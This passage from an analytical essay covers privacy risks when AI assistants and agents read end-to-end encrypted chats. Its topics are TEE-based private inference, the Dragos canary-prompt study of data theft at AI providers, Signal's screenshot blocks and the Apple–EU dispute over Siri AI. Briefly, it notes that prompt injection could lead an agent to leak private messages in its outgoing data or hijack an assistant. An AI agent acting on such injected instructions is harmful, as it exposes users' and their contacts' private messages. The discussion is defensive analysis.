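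The critics are mainly concerned with messages between people. Portnoy and Klosowski say in their title that secure messaging and AI "remain in conflict" despite TEEs. In 2025, Daniel Kahn Gillmor argued against Private Processing for the ACLU, the American civil-liberties group. He said such a service must keep three promises: the data stays confidential, nobody tampers with the code, and the attestation is truthful. His summary, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, says these promises rest on "shaky foundations," especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. Gillmor argues that people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

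Research on the hardware supports that warning. In an attack called TEE.fail, which Christakis and Swire cite, researchers placed a probe between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including some that sign attestations. With such a key, someone can make an unprotected computer appear to be a TEE. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is hard for a criminal to get but which Meta already has. Meta would still have to attack its own machines and keep the operation secret from the public and most of its staff. That is much harder than opening a log file but still possible, whereas decrypting a Signal message without the key is, as far as anyone knows, impossible.

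Much of this disagreement comes from comparing TEEs with different alternatives. A TEE is a large improvement for conversations with Meta AI, which would otherwise go to a server that Meta could read. But it adds a new risk for messages from friends, which no server could read before. Christakis and Swire are convincing about conversations with Meta AI, and Gillmor is convincing about messages from friends. Private Processing handles both. A person who asks for a summary of a group chat sends other people's messages to the TEE, and Meta has announced a feature called Side Chat that will let Meta AI draw on existing conversations.

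TEEs also suit chatbots better than agents. An agent that remembers a family's plans needs storage that lasts beyond a single request, and Private Processing has no such storage. An agent also has to send data out of the TEE, even if only an order to the ticket seller. If a prompt injection causes the agent to include a private message in that data, the hardware protects the message only until the agent sends it.

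### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026, the security firm Dragos published the results of a large test of what happens to data on AI companies' servers. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, by its chief research officer (Moore, 2026), describes how the firm put fake secrets into about two million prompts. The secrets included web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, and each appeared in one prompt and nowhere else. If anyone tried to use one, somebody must have read the prompt that contained it.

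Attackers were stealing data from three AI hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, one provider received a couple of hundred keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attackers stole every request sent in those periods, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). They also had keys from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos suspected they were copying traffic as it arrived.

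Some of the prompts stolen in the other two breaches had been sent with Zero Data Retention, a setting under which the provider is supposed to store nothing. The setting also failed without a break-in. From July to October, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that reached its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or no retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

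These results support Whittaker's worry about ordinary servers. They probably understate the problem, since a thief who reads a prompt without touching the bait goes undetected. They also support Christakis and Swire's view that a company's promise is a poor substitute for a technical barrier. But Dragos tested prompts sent to AI providers and did not measure how often private messages leak from phone assistants.

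OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, dropped three of them after the test. One was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based AI, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). The breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. That is probably true, but customers were paying for a TEE and didn't get its protection. A phone that refuses to send data without a valid attestation, as in step 3 above, is supposed to catch this kind of failure.

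Attestation can confirm which code a server is running, but that code can still have security flaws. In a separate attack in early November, someone ran malicious code at another TEE provider, NEAR AI, by exploiting a flaw in the software inside the TEE. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption of a third service, Venice, that would have let an insider read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed it.

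These are small companies, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software they share. Nothing published so far ties the thefts to Private Cloud Compute or Private Processing, which have received far more funding and scrutiny. The failures suggest that a TEE's safety depends heavily on how carefully a company sets it up and on whether outsiders keep checking it. Users cannot judge either of these themselves.

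In November 2026, Whittaker replied to the builders of these systems that the provider still decides how much privacy there is. Meta's actions that May give her argument some support. On May 8, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages, saying that few people had turned it on, and five days later it announced Incognito Chat. Meta also writes the app that checks the attestation, and it can change the app or withdraw the feature at any time.

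Signal could also weaken its own encryption in an update, so this objection is not specific to TEEs. But Signal's users have chosen to trust Signal. If a phone's assistant reads a Signal chat and sends it to a TEE, the chat's privacy depends on engineering decisions that neither Signal nor the other people in the chat had any part in.

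## Whether apps, users and their contacts can refuse

Whittaker's fifth premise, that an app can no longer guarantee privacy, is true only if nobody can reliably keep agents out. Signal has been trying to keep them out since May 2025, using features that Apple, Google and Microsoft designed for other purposes.

### The block on Recall

Signal started by blocking Recall, the Windows feature that regularly saves snapshots of the screen. It added a setting called Screen security to its Windows app and turned it on by default on Windows 11. The setting marks Signal's window as protected content, much as a streaming service does to stop people from recording a film. Software that captures the screen then records a blank area in place of the window.

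The block also prevented Signal users from taking their own screenshots on the computer, such as of an address or a threatening message they wanted to report, unless they first turned the setting off. The block could also interfere with screen magnifiers and other aids that capture the screen. Microsoft had given web browsers a way to mark private windows so that Recall would skip them, but Signal complained that it had no comparable way to block Recall without blocking other screenshots too.

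### The November 2026 measures

Signal now does much the same on iPhones with iOS 27. Its Block Siri AI setting stops Siri AI from capturing chats from the screen by blocking all screenshots, both inside the app and in the App Switcher, which shows thumbnails of open apps. The setting is on by default, and users can turn it off. While it is on, they cannot take screenshots in Signal, as on Windows. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, presents this loss as the main news. Cluley (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, notes that people may want screenshots of their own conversations for innocent reasons.

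On Android, Signal allows screenshots until it detects an assistant asking to read the screen. It then turns on Screen security, which blocks all screenshots in Signal until the user turns it off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), which draws partly on Signal's published code, explains why Signal does not block screenshots from the start. On many Android phones other than Google's Pixel, Signal cannot reliably detect an attempt to take a screenshot while screenshots are blocked, so the attempt would fail and Signal could not explain why.

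When Signal turns on Screen security automatically, a prompt lets the user turn it off, and the prompt then does not reappear for 90 days. Someone who turns the setting off to save one picture and forgets to turn it back on could leave their chats readable for three months without a reminder. On Android, Signal turns the setting on automatically only if it can detect the assistant. Cautious users can turn on Screen security themselves and leave it on.

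Signal has no such protection on Macs. Apple's developer tools there guard against continuous screen recording, but most agents take single screenshots, which Signal has found no reliable way to block. Signal can only advise Mac users to add it to Apple's list of apps that Siri AI may not read. The list doesn't stop agents from other companies, which can do more on a Mac than on an iPhone. Many people use Signal on both devices, so an agent on the Mac may be able to read a chat that Siri AI cannot read on the iPhone.

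On any device, blocking screenshots doesn't stop software that reads files on disk, and it doesn't reliably stop software with accessibility permission, which doesn't need a screenshot. Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, notes that Signal's announcement followed reports that Meta's agent Muse had been able to read Signal messages.

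Signal cannot block all software that uses the accessibility permission without also blocking the screen readers that blind users need to use the app. The operating system is better able to distinguish a screen reader from an agent. Since version 14, Android has let developers hide parts of a screen from accessibility software that is not declared as an assistive tool, so more selective blocking is technically possible.

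Klosowski calls Signal's update "a useful new barrier," which seems about right. It closes the easiest route on most recent phones, and users don't have to do anything. But it isn't a guarantee, because other routes remain open, and Signal itself calls the update incomplete.

### What users can switch off

On October 26, 2026, Apple released iOS 27.2 with a setting called Excluded Apps. In the phone's Siri settings, a user can choose apps that Siri, Search and suggestions should not be able to access. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), a user who excludes Signal can no longer ask Siri about a message on Signal's screen. One who excludes Apple's Messages can no longer have Siri read or answer texts. When Siri AI first came out, users had to change several switches to limit its access to an app, and neither they nor developers could stop it from reading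 the app's screen on request.

The Excluded Apps setting fulfilled a request that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had made in a campaign earlier in the year. It also suggests that Signal's demands are practical. The setting is separate from Signal's screenshot block, so Apple can evidently stop Siri AI from accessing an app without also stopping users from taking screenshots. Signal wants developers to have a similar switch.

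The same update gave Siri AI access to more sources, including voicemails, Safari history and photos attached in Messages, and let it recall past conversations with the user. For people who never opened the new setting, Siri could therefore reach more of their data than before. Apple's release notes don't make clear what Siri can still do with an app after a user excludes it.

Google's controls are less precise. Gemini has a list of connected apps, and users choose which ones to allow. Signal does not support this feature, so Gemini cannot get at its messages that way. Two other features can still expose them:

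- **Notifications.** Gemini can read notifications when a setting called Device Assistance is on. Gemini needs the same setting for basic jobs such as starting a timer, so the EFF reckons that most people already have it on. Users cannot turn it off for Signal alone.
- **Screen context.** This feature lets Gemini read the screen automatically. Users can stop it from using text or screenshots, but only for all apps at once. Even then, Gemini can still read the screen when someone deliberately asks about it.

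Excluded Apps nearly resolves Whittaker's objection for a careful iPhone owner whose only worry is Siri AI. It doesn't resolve her broader complaint, which is about what Signal can promise to everyone, including people who never look at their settings. The EFF says an operating system's AI should never have access to encrypted conversations without opt-in consent, but Excluded Apps is opt-out, so Siri AI can read an app until the user excludes it. Someone who turned on Siri AI for help with a calendar has not obviously agreed to let it read their private chats, though Apple could argue that turning it on was consent.

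There is also a good argument for leaving the decision to users. Kyle Howells objected to Apple's refusal to open its system to other assistants on the grounds that the data was his: "But it's MINE. Me, the user" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *No Siri AI in EU*). The same objection applies to a messaging app that stops its users from asking an assistant for help with their own messages. A person with poor eyesight, or one who returns from holiday to 400 group messages, may have good reasons to want that help.

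Signal's current design is largely consistent with this, because users can turn off its block. In practice, the disagreement is over the default and who sets it, which matters a great deal because most people leave defaults alone. Excluded Apps moves the choice from Apple to the user, but gives Signal no new control.

### The other people in the chat

An assistant that reads a conversation also reads messages from people who didn't choose it. Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, gives the example of an Uncle Dieter who has his assistant summarize the family's encrypted group chat, so that the rest of the family loses its privacy along with him. This weakens a common objection to Whittaker, that people choose their own assistants and a messaging app has no business overruling them, though the objection is persuasive for something like a diary, which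 involves only the user's own writing.

The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the 10 other members of a group independently has a 10% chance of running an agent that reads the chat. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

In a chat with one other person it would be 10%. The 10% is an assumption, not an estimate. As of late November 2026, Siri AI worked in only six languages and was not available on iPhones in the European Union or mainland China, while Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English. Friends also tend to have similar habits, so the members' choices are not really independent. If agent users cluster together, the same overall share of users will be spread across fewer groups, but some groups will contain several.

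In the same calculation, if Signal's default block cut each member's chance of having an agent that reads the chat from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one agent was reading it would fall to about 18%. A member who excluded Signal from Siri on their own phone would not change the figure, because it concerns the other ten phones. Users can ask their contacts to change their assistants' settings, but they have no way of making sure the contacts do so.

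Senders never had complete control over their messages, because recipients could always forward them. But a person who forwards a message picks it and usually knows they are passing it on. An agent may take in everything on the screen while doing an unrelated job, and its owner may not realize it. Some laws already treat recording differently from repeating what one heard. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential phone call to consent before anyone records it.

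The consequences could be serious for some groups. In March 2026 the digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) started a letter campaign to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others about the danger agents pose to Signal groups such as ICE Watch, in which people share sightings of American immigration officers. Many agents look at the screen only when someone calls on them, so Fight for the Future overstated the problem when it said that most are designed to read and save everything on their users' screens. But a larger group is more likely to include someone whose agent reads its messages, and when members barely know one another, an organizer has little hope of checking the settings on every phone.

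### What Signal wants from Apple, Google and Microsoft

Whittaker made two demands in her November post. First, developers should have an easy, well-documented way to opt their apps out of AI access. The opt-out should cover notifications, files and other system features as well as the screen, and should work "without undermining the core utility of an application." A setting that also disabled screenshots would not meet that standard. Second, the companies should publish technical specifications of how their agents get and process data. She also saw a growing need for tools to stop other companies' agents from exploiting deep permissions.

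The first demand depends on the second, because a developer cannot tell whether an opt-out works without knowing all the ways an assistant can reach an app. Publishing specifications would be a much smaller burden on the companies than the first demand, though the specifications might help attackers and competitors as well as Signal.

None of the three companies immediately responded to Starks on the day of the announcement. Three days later, Smalley reported that Google and Microsoft had declined to comment and that Apple had not immediately responded. None of them appears to have made a public commitment by early December. Whittaker wrote that Google and Apple were discussing the problem with Signal and that she was "cautiously optimistic," but she did not say what they had offered.

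Apple is adding stricter warnings to macOS 27.3 for other companies' tools that operate the computer, according to The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026). Apple is also building its own agent to control devices, use apps and browse the web, the newspaper reports. The warnings could help people who would otherwise give an agent deep access without thinking, but they do not give Signal a way to refuse that access.

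Signal also has a stake in this. Privacy is its main advantage over WhatsApp, which has far more users, and Whittaker calls the new assistants an existential threat to Signal. As a nonprofit that relies partly on donations, Signal also benefits from publicity as a defender of privacy. Because it does not sell an assistant, an opt-out would hurt it much less than it would hurt Apple or Google, whose assistants become less useful with every app that blocks them.

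This is a reason to check Signal's claims, though it doesn't make Whittaker wrong. Because Signal publishes its code, outsiders can check some of those claims and establish what triggers the Android block and how long the prompt takes to reappear. They cannot inspect Siri AI or Gemini as closely, which strengthens the case for her second demand.

### The dispute over Siri AI in Europe

Whittaker's remedy depends on operating system makers protecting other developers' apps fairly. A dispute between Apple and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives some reason to doubt that they will. The dispute is about competition and is not a response to Whittaker. It became public five months before Signal's November announcement.

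Apple blames the absence of Siri AI from European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act and the access the law would give rival assistants. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it had offered regulators a compromise, an intermediary called a "Trusted System Agent" that would stand between outside assistants and the user's data. Apple wanted to release Siri AI in the EU first, then phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

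The European Commission gives a different account. Its *EU Citizens Q&A* states that nothing in the law prevented Apple from releasing Siri AI and that Apple alone decided to withhold it. Other companies' assistants would get equivalent access "subject to user consent." The Commission also says that Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply with the law and mainly asked for an exemption of at least 18 months.

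Apple's concern about security is reasonable, since attackers can hijack an assistant through prompt injection, and users have to trust each additional company that can access their messages. But Apple's conduct suggests that privacy is not its only reason. It planned to release Siri AI on Macs in the EU, and Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Macs are relatively unrestricted and that outside software raises many of the same risks there. Tsai calls the Trusted System Agent "vaporware" and notes that Apple's marketing chief said in June that no engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors.

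An intermediary would also be hard to build well. Howells gives the example of asking an assistant to find where a friend suggested going swimming. If the assistant could not read the messages, the intermediary would have to find the relevant one and pass on the answer. Apple's software would then do most of the work of interpreting the messages, and the rival assistant could be only as good as Apple allowed.

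The two sides have since sounded more conciliatory. In October, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). Aymeric (2026, *Siri AI*), citing Bloomberg, still expected no release on European iPhones before spring 2027.

The dispute complicates Whittaker's remedy because a company that decides which assistants may read messages can use the same rule to protect its users and shut out its competitors. Signal would gain little from an opt-out that blocked outside agents but not Siri AI. An opt-out that applied equally to every assistant, including Apple's, would be better for privacy. Regulators would also have less reason to suspect Apple of using it to shut out competitors, since Apple would be giving up the same access.

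European policy is increasing the number of agents that such an opt-out would have to cover. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that Google let competing assistants operate apps on Android phones as Gemini does, for example to send an email or share a photo. The Commission relies on consent as a safeguard, but only the phone's user has to give it. Uncle Dieter could agree to a third company's assistant as easily as to Apple's, and his family would have no say.

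Large app companies could also use a developer opt-out against competitors. Meta could cite privacy to keep Siri AI and Gemini out of WhatsApp while continuing to offer its own Meta AI there. Limiting the opt-out to end-to-end encrypted apps would not prevent this, because WhatsApp is end-to-end encrypted.
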